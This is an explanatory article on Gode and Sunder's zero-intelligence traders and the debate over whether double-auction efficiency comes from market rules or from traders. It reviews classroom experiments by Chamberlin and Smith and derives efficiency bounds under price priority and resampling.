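# Zero-intelligence traders and whether market efficiency resides in the rules

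## Double auctions, gains from trade and the question before 1993

Zero-intelligence traders are computer programs that choose their bids and asks at random. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced them in 1993 and found that a market made up of these programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, as long as none could trade at a loss. They attributed this to the market's rules. Economists have disputed that conclusion ever since, as part of an older debate about how much a market's ability to capture those gains depends on its rules and how much on the people trading in it.

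The market in the experiment was a double auction, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. It is called "double" because both sides quote prices, whereas at an auction house only the buyers do. Stock and commodity exchanges work in broadly this way. A double auction is continuous if trades happen as orders arrive, and synchronised if the operator collects orders and then matches them.

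### One small market

In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each buyer a value, the most they can pay for a unit without loss, and each seller a cost, the least they can accept without loss. Sellers bear the cost only if they sell. Traders cannot see each other's values or costs.

Suppose a buyer who values a good at 10 trades with a seller whose cost is 1. The trade creates a surplus of 9, the value minus the cost, whatever the price. The price only determines how the surplus is divided. At a price of 4, the buyer gains 6 and the seller 3, while at a price of 8, the buyer gains 2 and the seller 7.

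Tubaro (2009) gives an example of a whole market in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* and credits the example to Robert Sugden. Five buyers have values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Each wants to trade one unit. The table lists the values from highest to lowest and the costs from lowest to highest.

| Unit | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Value minus cost |
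|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2nd | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3rd | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4th | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| 5th | 2 | 9 | −7 |

The trades in the first three rows give a total surplus of 15, which is the maximum possible, because a fourth unit would cost its seller 7 and be worth only 4 to its buyer. Units that are traded when surplus is at its maximum, like those in the first three rows, are called intramarginal, and units that are not, like those in the last two, are called extramarginal.

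The equilibrium price is the price at which the quantity demanded equals the quantity supplied. Here any price between 5 and 6 is an equilibrium, since three buyers then want to buy and three sellers want to sell. At 7.50 two buyers would face four willing sellers, and at 3.50 four buyers would face two willing sellers. If someone could announce a price of 5.50 and hold everyone to it, the intramarginal traders would trade, the others would stay out, and the surplus would be 15.

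Allocative efficiency is the surplus actually obtained as a percentage of the largest surplus obtainable. It can be low even when everybody trades and nobody loses. Suppose five buyers have values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If each buyer trades with the seller whose cost is 1 below the buyer's value, each trade creates a surplus of 1, for a total of 5. The largest obtainable surplus is 15, so efficiency is 33%.

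Total surplus is the sum of the values of the buyers who buy, minus the sum of the costs of the sellers who sell. Pairing therefore affects surplus only by determining who trades. If the three intramarginal buyers trade with the three intramarginal sellers, the surplus is 15 however they are paired. If all ten traders trade, the surplus is only 30 minus 25, or 5, because the additional sellers' costs exceed the additional buyers' values by 10.

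Prices can be far from equilibrium without changing that total. If the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 5 at a price of 9, the buyer with value 8 buys from the seller with cost 3 at a price of 4, and the buyer with value 6 buys from the seller with cost 1 at a price of 2, efficiency is 100% even though none of these prices is near the equilibrium range. Evidence of efficiency is therefore not automatically evidence of price convergence, meaning that trade prices settle near the equilibrium price, or vice versa.

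Sunder, in *The importance of structural rationality*, lists three ways for a market to fall short of full efficiency, and the small market can illustrate each:

- People make a losing trade. If the buyer with a value of 2 somehow buys from the seller with a cost of 9, that trade destroys 7.
- People miss a profitable trade. If the 6 and the 5 never find each other after the other two trades have gone through, the market forgoes 1.
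- An extramarginal trader takes the place of an intramarginal one, which economists call displacement. If the seller with a cost of 7 gets to the 10 first and shuts out the seller with a cost of 5, the best remaining total is 13.

A ban on losing trades addresses only the first of these three, and it would still allow the pairing that yields 33%.

### Chamberlin's haggling students

Edward Chamberlin ran the first published market experiments on his Harvard students and reported them in 1948, according to Plott's *Industrial Organization Theory and Experimental Economics*. Vernon Smith took part in one, and MobLab's *How a Simple Classroom Experiment Altered the Field of Economics* quotes his recollection of it. Chamberlin gave each buyer a card with a maximum price and each seller a card with a minimum. The students walked around the room and haggled in pairs, moving on to someone else if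 they couldn't agree. When a pair agreed, they handed in their cards and Chamberlin wrote the price on the blackboard.

The results differed from the textbook diagram. Prices fluctuated, and the students made more trades than the equilibrium quantity in 42 of the 46 markets and never made fewer. Chamberlin thought his own field, the theory of monopolistic competition, explained this better than supply and demand did.

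*Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture* (Bergstrom 2004) supplied the proof that Chamberlin had not. An outcome is exhaustive if no remaining buyer and seller could trade profitably with each other. If an exhaustive outcome had fewer trades than equilibrium, at least one intramarginal buyer and one intramarginal seller would not have traded. But every intramarginal value exceeds every intramarginal cost (in the small market, the lowest such value is 6 and the highest such cost is 5), so those two could still trade profitably, and the outcome would not be exhaustive. Haggling that continues until no profitable trade remains therefore produces at least the equilibrium number of trades, and it can easily produce more.

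Chamberlin never recorded fewer trades than the equilibrium number, partly because he added some himself. In four or five cases he found a profitable trade that the students had missed and entered it at the midpoint price, reasoning that the pair would have found each other with more time. Bergstrom and Eugene Kwok repeated the exercise in 31 classrooms without adding missed trades. Excess trading was again frequent, but a few classes made fewer trades than the equilibrium number, and more than a third of the sessions with experienced traders matched it exactly.

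Excess trading can reduce surplus only slightly. Bergstrom describes a market with 16 sellers whose cost is $10 and 8 whose cost is $30, facing 16 buyers whose value is $20 and 8 whose value is $40. Equilibrium is 16 trades at $20, for a surplus of $320. If buyers and sellers are instead paired at random, and each pair trades whenever it can do so at a profit, the number of trades exceeds 16 with a probability above 0.98, and the most likely number is 19. Each extra trade brings in a $20 buyer and a $30 seller, which reduces surplus by $10. Nineteen trades therefore yield $290, or 91% of the maximum. Efficiency figures above 90% are worth reading with this example in mind, because in some markets random pairing and a refusal to trade at a loss are enough to capture most of the available surplus.

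### Smith's public auction

In 1955 Smith, by then at Purdue University, returned to what he called Chamberlin's "silly" experiment. He reported ten tests in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962). He kept the cards but let any buyer or seller raise a hand and shout a price to the whole room. Anyone on the other side could accept it. After a trade, the two dropped out for the rest of the period, which lasted five to ten minutes. Smith then reopened the market several times with the same cards, giving everyone a new unit to buy or sell each time.

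He also told buyers not to pay more than the number on their card, and sellers not to sell below theirs under any condition. The ban on losing trades was therefore an instruction from the experimenter.

Smith's first test had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, with an equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. The cards allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25, but actual prices over five periods ranged from $1.70 to $2.25. Smith measured convergence by the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price, as a percentage of that price. This measure fell from 11.8% in the first period to 3.5% in the fifth. Five buyers and five sellers were extramarginal, meaning they would not trade at equilibrium. Only one of these buyers and one of these sellers traded, both in the fourth period.

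The numbers on the cards did not guarantee this result. Smith pointed out that every buyer in that test could have traded with a seller holding the same number, the $3.25 buyer with the $3.25 seller and so on down. All eleven pairs would have traded without a loss, and the surplus would have been zero. Supply and demand schedules, he wrote, can only "set broad limits on the behavior of the market", so something else had to explain why the traders reached a good allocation instead of a bad one.

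Smith changed two things about Chamberlin's market, and either could explain the different result. His traders heard every quote in a public auction, and they traded over several periods, whereas Chamberlin ran each market for only one. The auction is the more obvious explanation, but Smith leaned towards repetition. He could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some kind of learning.

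Smith's individual tests give mixed evidence on whether the rules explain convergence. In the eighth, he let only sellers quote prices, and convergence was the poorest of the ten tests. When he then let buyers quote too, the average price rose from $2.12 to $2.23, against an equilibrium of $2.25. This suggests an effect of the rules, but Smith attributed the low prices partly to buyers' memory. Buyers who had overpaid in the first period refused high asks for the rest of the test, which helped keep prices below equilibrium.

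The fourth test is better evidence that people matter. Every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, and the sellers held out for more. Prices settled about 20 cents too high. Smith later ran the same design with cash payments, including a small sum that made it worthwhile to sell at cost, and by the third period every trade was at $3.10. The auction rules and the schedules were the same in both versions, but the traders' incentives were different. Smith's tightest prices came from a graduate class in economic theory, which might mean that sophistication helps, although that class also had its own set of cards.

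### Becker's random shoppers

In the same year and the same journal, Gary Becker published "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory." He argued that economists can derive the law of demand, the proposition that people buy less of a good when its price rises, without assuming that consumers are rational.

Peck (2006) gives the algebra. A consumer with income I spends a random share α of it on a good with price p, and so buys αI/p units. Across many such consumers, the mean purchase is the mean of α times I/p, which falls as p rises. In Becker's case α is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its mean is one half. With an income of 100, the average shopper buys 10 units at a price of 5 and 5 units at a price of 10. The average falls without anyone weighing up the options, because the higher price puts some of the old purchases out of reach.

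Peck adds that this average demand is identical to that of a consumer who maximises a Cobb-Douglas utility function, a standard textbook form under which people spend a fixed share of income on each good. An economist who saw only the averages could not tell whether shoppers were optimising or picking at random.

Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into the claim about markets, and the warning seems right, because Becker had derived a demand curve, not a whole market. As Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's consumers were still price takers, facing a price that somebody else had set. According to an article at Econlib, Kirzner added that not everyone in a market can be a price taker, so at least some people must be acting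 with a purpose if the market is to reach equilibrium.

Becker did not explain where the price came from. According to Sunder, Becker assumed Walrasian tâtonnement, in which a fictional auctioneer calls out prices and allows no trade until demand equals supply. Hardly any real market works like that. In Smith's auction, each deal was binding as soon as two people made it, at whatever price they had agreed on.

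### The missing experiment

By the early 1990s economists had run many double auctions with human subjects, and prices kept converging to equilibrium. Sunder recalls being surprised when Charles Plott showed such results at a 1980 workshop, because the auction bore so little resemblance to the tâtonnement story that was supposed to explain them. He writes that economists often assumed equilibrium came from the way people traded. Smith's experiments could not show whether it came from the traders or the rules, because his subjects brought memories, a wish to do well and some skill at bargaining to the auction. No test had removed these while keeping the rules.

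Berczi (1979), in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited*, had already replaced the haggling students in Chamberlin's market with a computer. Chamberlin had found a high volume of trade and average prices consistently lower than a perfect market would give. According to Berczi, Chamberlin could explain the volume but not the prices. But traders in Chamberlin's market bargained privately, with no public bids to beat.

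No one had yet run the equivalent test on Smith's auction. Becker had already described suitable traders, people who choose at random from whatever they can afford, and Gode and Sunder put such traders in the auction.

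## The 1993 experiment and the argument built on it

Gode and Sunder came across their result largely by accident. As Sunder tells it, the work grew out of the stock market crash of 1987, which the press and most investigators blamed on program trading, in which computers place the orders. Sunder was sceptical because he thought a program that imitated a human trader ought to produce much the same prices, only faster. He designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, hoping to learn how a double auction works internally and what sort of program makes money in it.

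Sunder already had software, written in 1984, for running markets over a small network of personal computers. He and Gode extended it so that both people and programs could trade, and they developed a language in which students could write trading strategies.

### A one-line trading program

In 1989 twelve traders, most of them MBA students, traded in a market, six as buyers and six as sellers. One seller could sell up to six units. The first cost her $34, the second $46, and each later unit cost more. None of the traders knew that the equilibrium price lay between $82 and $86, but prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

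Sunder then asked each student to write a program, and twelve of these programs traded with the same values and costs. Prices started near $100, the midpoint of the permitted $0 to $200, and soon moved into the equilibrium range, although they remained volatile. The programs had little in common with one another, or with the way the students traded at the keyboard.

The students found the programming difficult and wanted to compete against a program written by Sunder. He and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. It picked a price at random, avoiding only prices at which it would lose money. When twelve copies of it traded with each other, prices varied more than in the two earlier markets but still ended up near equilibrium. Efficiency was around 99%, almost the same as in the human market.

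Gode and Sunder were convinced that their software had a bug. They spent months looking and found many, but none that changed the result. They then solved some simplified markets mathematically and again found that random bidding could be this efficient. When they presented the work at a conference at the University of Arizona, they heard the objection that the result might be an artefact of the supply and demand schedules they had used, so they ran more simulations.

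### The traders and the rules

Gode and Sunder (1993) reported the experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. It had three kinds of trader: humans; ZI-C traders, which pick prices at random but never at a loss; and ZI-U traders, which may also pick prices at a loss. According to Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, each kind traded separately in five markets, each with its own supply and demand schedules. The humans were graduate business students, according to a review by Ladley.

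According to a summary of the design in a Computing Research Association archive, there were twelve traders, six buyers and six sellers, and six periods of 30 seconds each. At the start of each period, buyers received the right to buy one or more units and sellers the right to sell one or more.

Smith's traders had shouted their prices across a room, whereas here a computer handled the orders. Modeling Commons' *Zero Intelligence Trading Updated*, a later re-creation of the experiment, quotes three simplifications from the original paper:

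- Each bid, ask and trade was for a single unit.
- A trade cancelled all the bids and asks that nobody had accepted.
- When a bid and an ask crossed, the trade took place at whichever of the two prices came first.

Only the highest bid and the lowest ask counted at any moment. A buyer could replace the best bid only by offering more, and a seller could replace the best ask only by asking for less.

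Accounts of the experiment differ on how many units each trader had. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, by Cliff (2022), and some other summaries describe traders who each wanted to trade only one unit. But the rule in the original paper limits each order to one unit, which is different from limiting each trader to one. Tubaro and Sunder describe traders with several units, and the CRA summary allows for them, so traders probably had several units each.

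The experiment's rules, not the trading program, set the order in which traders with several units had to trade them. A buyer's first unit was worth at least as much as the second, and the buyer had to buy the first before bidding for the second. A seller had to sell the cheapest unit first. A ZI-C buyer with values of 90 and 70 would therefore bid no more than 90 until it had bought one unit, and no more than 70 after that.

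### From random bids to a trade

Write v for a buyer's value for the unit it is trying to buy, c for a seller's cost for the unit it is trying to sell, and U(a, b) for a random number between a and b, with every number in that range equally likely. With a price ceiling of 200, the two bidding rules are:

| Trader | Buyer's bid | Seller's ask |
|---|---|---|
| ZI-U | U(0, 200) | U(0, 200) |
| ZI-C | U(0, v) | U(c, 200) |

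The no-loss constraint is the only difference between the rows. A ZI-C buyer with a value of 90 is as likely to bid 5 as 85, but it never bids 91. It also doesn't learn from a rejected bid. Its next bid is another draw from the same range and may well be lower.

This example of how such orders turn into a trade uses the small market with buyers' values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers' costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The price ceiling is 12, and ZI-C traders submit orders one at a time. The numbers below are one possible set of random draws.

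| Order | Result | Best bid | Best ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with value 6 bids 2 | Becomes the best bid | 2 | none |
| Seller with cost 7 asks 11 | Becomes the best ask | 2 | 11 |
| Buyer with value 10 bids 7 | Replaces the bid of 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Buyer with value 8 bids 5 | No effect, as 5 is below 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Seller with cost 3 asks 6 | Trades with the bid of 7 | none | none |

The trade takes place at 7, because the bid came before the ask. The buyer gains 3 and the seller 4, for a surplus of 7. The two traders leave for the rest of the period because each had only one unit. The ask of 11 disappears, and the other eight traders start again with no bids or asks on display.

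ZI-U traders follow the same procedure but can make trades that ZI-C traders cannot. Suppose the buyer with a value of 2 bids 11 and the seller with a cost of 9 then asks 4. They trade at 11, so the seller gains 2 and the buyer loses 9.

Many of the orders ZI-C traders submit don't lead to a trade. Suppose the price ceiling is 200, and a buyer with a value of 90 and a seller with a cost of 80 each submit one order. They could trade at a profit, but the chance that the bid meets the ask is only 1 in 216. Cliff points out that when the ceiling is high, sellers spend most of their time asking for prices that no buyer can pay. Random traders therefore need many attempts, which a computer can easily provide.

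### Efficiency in the five markets

Niu and Parsons reproduce the mean efficiency of each kind of trader from the original paper, in per cent:

| Market | ZI-U traders | ZI-C traders | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Market 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Market 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Market 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Market 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

Humans achieved lower efficiency than ZI-C traders in three of the five markets. The gap was only 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points in Markets 1 and 2, but 6.9 points in Market 5. Humans did better in Markets 3 and 4, by about one point each. Across all five markets, ZI-C traders averaged 98.7% and humans 97.6%, but without Market 5 the humans would have been ahead by 0.4 points. These results suggest that humans had no consistent advantage in efficiency, but they don't justify concluding that random bidding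 beats human judgement. The percentages also don't show why humans did so much worse in Market 5. The students may have missed profitable trades or let extramarginal traders displace intramarginal ones.

Gode and Sunder wanted to know how much of the difference between ZI-U and human markets came from intelligence and the pursuit of profit, and how much from what they called market discipline, meaning the no-loss constraint. The ZI-C traders let them split the difference in two:

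human − ZI-U = (ZI-C − ZI-U) + (human − ZI-C)

In Market 4, humans were 50.3 points more efficient than ZI-U traders. The constraint accounts for 49.4 of those points, and everything else about the humans accounts for the other 0.9. In Market 3, the constraint accounts for 22.3 points and everything else for 1.0. From this, Gode and Sunder concluded that human motivation and cognitive ability have an effect of "a second-order magnitude at best" (quoted in Tubaro).

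This way of dividing the difference credits the constraint with whatever it achieves by itself, and humans only with what they add to it. But humans can avoid losses on their own. If Gode and Sunder had counted that ability as part of human intelligence, they would have credited the traders with most of the 50.3 points in Market 4, and the arithmetic doesn't show which way of counting is right.

### Why ZI-U traders don't score zero

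The small market helps explain how traders who ignored their own values and costs captured 90% of the surplus in two markets. ZI-U traders will buy or sell at any price, so with enough time they trade every unit. The surplus is then total value minus total cost, whoever trades with whom. Here that is 30 − 25 = 5 out of a possible 15, or 33%.

The result depends heavily on the extramarginal units. If the two most expensive sellers had costs of 6 each, instead of 7 and 9, the maximum would still be 15, but trading every unit would yield 30 − 21 = 9, or 60%. If their costs were 12 and 14, trading every unit would yield 30 − 35 = −5, a net loss of value. Sunder likewise argues that the efficiency of allocation by decree can be arbitrarily low, even negative, depending on the extramarginal units.

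The ZI-U column therefore probably reflects the five sets of schedules more than anything the auction did, so the headline figure of nearly 100% has to be compared with each market's baseline. In Market 1 the baseline was already 90%, so the constraint could add at most 10 points, and it added 9.9. In Market 4 it cut the lost surplus from 51.2% to 1.8%, the most impressive result in the table, because careless trading loses so much surplus under schedules like those.

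### What happened to prices

The evidence on prices was more mixed. Niu and Parsons report that ZI-U prices showed little pattern and no tendency to settle, while human prices settled near equilibrium after some early adjustment. ZI-C prices fell in between. They were more volatile than human prices and didn't improve from one period to the next, as expected of traders with no memory, but they moved slowly towards equilibrium within each period.

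Gode and Sunder tested this movement statistically. For each position in the sequence of trades, they used the root mean squared deviation to measure how far prices typically were from equilibrium. They then regressed this deviation on the position in the sequence. Tubaro reports that the coefficients were significantly negative, so later trades tended to be closer to equilibrium than earlier ones.

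Gode and Sunder attributed this pattern to a narrowing of the range of possible prices during each period. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade early and leave, and the remaining traders have less room for extreme prices. When the next period begins, everyone gets their units back and the range is wide again. Gode and Sunder called the pattern convergence and credited it to market discipline, but critics object that prices that start afresh every period haven't converged in the sense that Smith's did.

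Cliff mentions that Gode and Sunder acknowledged ZI-C traders did worse than humans on another measure, profit dispersion. This is the root mean squared difference between each trader's actual profit and the profit that trader would make at the equilibrium price. In the earlier example, the buyer with a value of 10 and the seller with a cost of 3 traded at 7. At a price of 5.50, the buyer would have gained 4.50 instead of 3, and the seller 2.50 instead of 4. Allocative efficiency doesn't measure this difference in how the profit is divided.

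### The argument

Gode and Sunder wrote in the abstract of their 1993 paper that a double auction's efficiency "derives largely from its structure", whatever the traders want, know or learn. In the body of the paper, in a passage quoted by Gjerstad and Shachat, Gode and Sunder named market discipline as the primary cause of this efficiency and added that learning, intelligence and profit motivation are not necessary. They also connected the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which they thought could produce aggregate rationality even from individual irrationality.

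These conclusions depend on several separate claims. Readers sometimes add a further one about objectives, which takes the argument from what causes efficiency to where the aim of efficiency is located. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. The traders sought nothing.
2. Their markets captured nearly all the surplus.
3. The no-loss constraint belongs to the market.
4. The result is not peculiar to the markets and traders tested.

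   *So the rules produce the efficiency.*

5. An objective lives in whatever reliably produces it. *(Readers may add this step. Gode and Sunder do not take it.)*

   *So the objective lives in the rules.*

The traders' program is the evidence that they sought nothing. Gode and Sunder wrote it, so they knew that the traders didn't maximise, remember or learn, whereas an experimenter has to guess at the motives of human subjects. It is harder to say whether a program that never makes a losing offer really seeks nothing. The answer depends partly on whether the ban on losing offers belongs to the market or to the trader.

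The best-supported premise is that the markets captured nearly all the surplus. Efficiency with ZI-C traders was at least 97.1% in all five markets.

Gode and Sunder treated the constraint as part of the market, arguing that the market had to forbid losing trades because traders who made losses would be unable to settle their accounts. Much of their argument depends on this classification. The auction handled bids and asks the same way for ZI-U traders as for ZI-C traders, yet in Market 4 the ZI-U traders lost half the surplus. If the constraint is a trait of the trader, as Gjerstad and Shachat argue, then the large improvement from ZI-U to ZI-C came from changing the traders, not the rules.

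These comparisons also all used a double auction, so they can't show how ZI-C traders would have done under different rules. In Bergstrom's example, traders who were paired at random, without an auction, and refused to trade at a loss captured 91% of the surplus.

The fourth premise goes furthest beyond the data, which come from five sets of schedules, one type of auction and markets in which all the programs were identical. Other economists soon generalised from the paper anyway. Gjerstad and Shachat, who counted 569 citations of it by April 2021, quote Preston McAfee and John McMillan's 1996 conclusion that well-designed rules of competition can bring a market close to efficiency even when traders can't work out their own interests. Gode and Sunder were more guarded in places, writing "largely" in their abstract and calling the market a "partial substitute" for individual rationality in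 their subtitle.

The efficiency figures are evidence about what produces the result, but they don't support the further step of saying whose objective it is. That step is easy to add because a market that reliably reaches a desirable result without anyone in it trying to looks as if it has an aim of its own. Sunder (2022) comes close to speaking this way when he uses the phrase "embedded in the rules and structure of markets" in discussing social surplus.

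## How the auction rules turn random bids into an efficient allocation

The 1993 simulations showed that random traders could reach nearly full efficiency, but not why. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder tried to explain this by examining how each rule changes the chance that the wrong person trades. In that paper and another from 1993, they simplified the market to a few cases where they could calculate expected efficiency as well as simulate it.

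### Why displacement is the loss that matters

ZI-C traders never make losing trades, so their markets lose surplus only through missed trades and displacement. The freedom to refuse an offer isn't enough to prevent losing trades, as Sunder points out, because a buyer who doesn't know what a good is worth to them can't tell which offers to refuse. He therefore assumes that traders have the judgement to avoid losses. (Whether that judgement counts as a market rule is a separate dispute.)

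Missed trades become unlikely if the auction goes on long enough. The buyer and seller in the earlier example have only a 1 in 216 chance of trading on one pair of random orders, but about a 99% chance of trading at least once over 1,000 pairs.

More trading time doesn't correct displacement. *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) gives the example of a seller with a cost of $7 and two buyers with values of $19 and $13. If the seller trades with the $13 buyer, the surplus is $6 instead of $12, and efficiency is 50%. Neither the seller nor the $13 buyer has lost money, and the $19 buyer has no one left to buy from.

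Resale would solve the problem, since the $13 buyer could sell the good to the $19 buyer. Gode and Sunder excluded it because, with enough time, resale always brings efficiency to 100%, regardless of the other rules. They also argue that resale is often impractical for services, perishable goods and goods whose quality the next buyer can't check. This analysis doesn't cover markets for shares and other assets, where traders do resell.

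The expected loss from displacement is the probability that it happens multiplied by the surplus lost when it does. The surplus lost depends only on the traders' values and costs, but the probability also depends on the auction rules.

### Price priority and the 75% bound

Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at 1, and n other buyers each value it at β, a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible surplus is 1. If one of the β buyers gets the unit, the surplus is β and the loss is 1 − β.

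Without a price system, the unit might go to a buyer chosen at random. The probability of displacement is then n/(n + 1), or 90% with nine β buyers. As n grows, displacement becomes almost certain and expected efficiency falls towards β, which may be close to zero.

Two rules create a basic price system. Offers are binding, so that a buyer can't win with a bid it has no intention of paying, and price priority gives the unit to the highest bidder. Suppose each buyer makes one random bid between 0 and its value, with every price in that range equally likely, and the seller accepts the highest. If there are very many β buyers, expected efficiency follows in three steps:

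1. The highest of very many random bids between 0 and β is almost exactly β.
2. The buyer with a value of 1 therefore wins if it bids more than β. The probability of this is 1 − β, and the surplus is 1.
3. Otherwise, with probability β, one of the β buyers wins, and the surplus is β.

Expected efficiency = (1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

Expected efficiency equals 1 − β(1 − β), where β is the probability of displacement and 1 − β is the efficiency lost when it happens. The product β(1 − β) is largest when β is 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so expected efficiency can't fall below 75%.

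| Value of β | Probability of displacement | Loss if it happens | Expected efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.7 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.3 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.1 | 91% |

The more likely extramarginal buyers are to displace buyers who value the good more, the less surplus each displacement loses. If β, the extramarginal buyers' value for the good, is 0.1, they would waste most of the surplus by winning, but they can't bid more than 0.1 and rarely win. If β is 0.9, they win most of the time, but little surplus is lost. This happens because β sets both how high these buyers can bid and how much surplus they create if they win. It doesn't come from the buyers' strategy, since ZI-C buyers don't weigh the profit from a low bid against the risk of losing the unit, as strategic buyers would.

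The bound assumes the worst case, an unlimited number of extramarginal buyers. With n of them, the probability of displacement under price priority is βn/(n + 1), which is β times the probability under random allocation. If β is 1/2, expected efficiency is 87.5% with one extramarginal buyer and 77.5% with nine.

The result also depends on the no-loss constraint. Price priority favours buyers with higher values only if bids are related to values. If all the buyers ignored their values and bid at random between 0 and 1, each would be equally likely to make the highest bid, and the probability of displacement would return to n/(n + 1), as if there were no price system. The rise in the lower bound from zero to 75% therefore depends on both the price-priority rule and the no-loss constraint.

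### Adding asks and repeated rounds

Suppose the seller also names a price, a random ask between 0 and 1. An extramarginal buyer then displaces the intramarginal buyer only if the best extramarginal bid is higher than both the intramarginal buyer's bid and the seller's ask. With very many extramarginal buyers and β at 1/2, the probability of displacement in the first round is 1/4, half the probability when only buyers named prices.

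Asks also make it possible for nobody to trade. With one buyer who values the unit at 1 and one seller whose cost is 0, the bid reaches the ask only half the time. Sunder gives the same figure, 50%, as the expected efficiency of random traders when a synchronised double auction ends after one round, and reports that further rounds raise the lower bound to 81%. In this type of auction, everyone submits an order before the market compares the highest bid with the lowest ask.

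His summary leaves open what happens to orders that don't lead to a trade. The 81% figure fits a market in which they stand until somebody improves on them. With very many β buyers, each round then has three possible outcomes until the buyer with a value of 1 bids above β or somebody trades:

- **The intramarginal buyer bids above β.** The probability is 1 − β. No extramarginal buyer can beat this bid, so the right buyer eventually gets the unit.
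- **Both the intramarginal bid and the ask are below β.** The probability is β². An extramarginal buyer gets the unit.
- **The intramarginal bid is below β and the ask is above it.** The probability is β(1 − β). Nobody trades, and there is another round.

If D is the overall probability of displacement, then D = β² + β(1 − β)D, which gives:

D = β² / (1 − β + β²)

When β is 1/2, D is 1/3, compared with 1/2 in the auction without asks. Expected efficiency is 1 − (1 − β)D, which is lowest, at 81%, when β is about 0.64. If everyone had to draw a new order in every round, the lowest value would be about 79%, because a buyer who had bid above β without trading could lose that bid and draw a worse one.

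Extramarginal sellers can cause a loss, but they can also offset part of it. Suppose another seller has a cost of 1 − α, and an extramarginal buyer takes the free unit. The buyer with a value of 1 can still buy from the expensive seller and create a surplus of α, so the loss is 1 − α − β instead of 1 − β. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.4, the second trade cuts the loss from 0.6 to 0.3. There are then two trades where equilibrium has one, so displacement can lead to the kind of excess trading that Chamberlin saw in his classroom. Sunder reports a minimum efficiency of about 80% with unlimited extramarginal traders on both sides.

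### Collecting orders and making them public

Price priority applies only to the bids that have arrived. If a seller accepts the first bid that comes in, the highest bidder has no advantage, and the probability of displacement is again n/(n + 1). Collecting bids before choosing one makes price priority more effective.

Suppose one buyer values the good at 1, nine value it at 1/2, and they bid in random order. If the seller accepts the first bid, the probability that a lower-value buyer displaces the high-value buyer is 90%. It falls to 70% if the seller waits for five bids and takes the highest, and to 45% if the seller waits for all ten.

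A continuous auction loses some of this protection because a trade happens as soon as a bid and an ask cross. Sunder concludes that it's less efficient than a synchronised auction but may still be preferable because it discovers prices faster. The 1993 experiment used a continuous auction, and he says he assumed synchronised orders in the later model for convenience. The 81% bound therefore explains how the rules work but isn't guaranteed to hold in the market Gode and Sunder simulated.

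Public bids and asks can also reduce displacement. An intramarginal buyer who sees an extramarginal bid can outbid it immediately, and an intramarginal seller can undercut an extramarginal ask. This helps only if traders respond to the prices they see. Random traders don't do so on their own, so the market has to make them, for example by accepting only bids that improve on the best one.

In the 1993 markets, traders had to trade their most profitable unit first. This rule also helps, because it initially keeps out their later units, which are more likely to be extramarginal. When Gode and Sunder kept the same market-wide schedules but gave each unit to a separate trader, all the extramarginal units could compete from the start, and efficiency fell. Adding more extramarginal traders lowered it further.

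### Whether traders submit fresh orders after each trade

As a simplification, every trade in the 1993 experiment cancelled all unaccepted bids and asks. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, found that this rule was crucial to efficiency. Cancellation frees traders from their old orders and gives them another chance to draw a good price. LiCalzi and colleagues call this resampling.

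They simulated continuous auctions in which each ZI-C trader wanted to trade one unit and had a random value or cost between 0 and 1. With full resampling, each trade cleared the order book and put everyone who hadn't traded back in the queue. Without it, each trader submitted one order, which stayed in force until it led to a trade or the session ended. In 500 runs of each version with 200 traders, the average results were:

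| Share of the largest possible surplus | Full resampling | No resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained | 91.0% | 49.7% |
| Lost through missed trades | 5.5% | 49.5% |
| Lost through extramarginal trades | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The least efficient run with full resampling, at 75.9%, did better than the most efficient run without it, at 68.4%. Average efficiency was also higher in larger markets, rising from 73.5% with 40 traders to 94.9% with 1,000 when there was resampling, and from 44.1% to 51.7% when there was not.

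Without resampling, the loss came almost entirely from missed trades. An intramarginal buyer who happened to bid far too little could not correct the bid. The same problem limits efficiency to 50% in the one-round auction above.

Resampling made displacement worse. The average gap between the best bid and the best ask was 0.327 with full resampling. Without resampling, old orders stayed on the book, which narrowed the average gap to 0.152. A narrower gap leaves less room for an extramarginal trader to get a deal. Clearing the book helps traders find a partner, but it also removes the good offers that kept extramarginal traders out.

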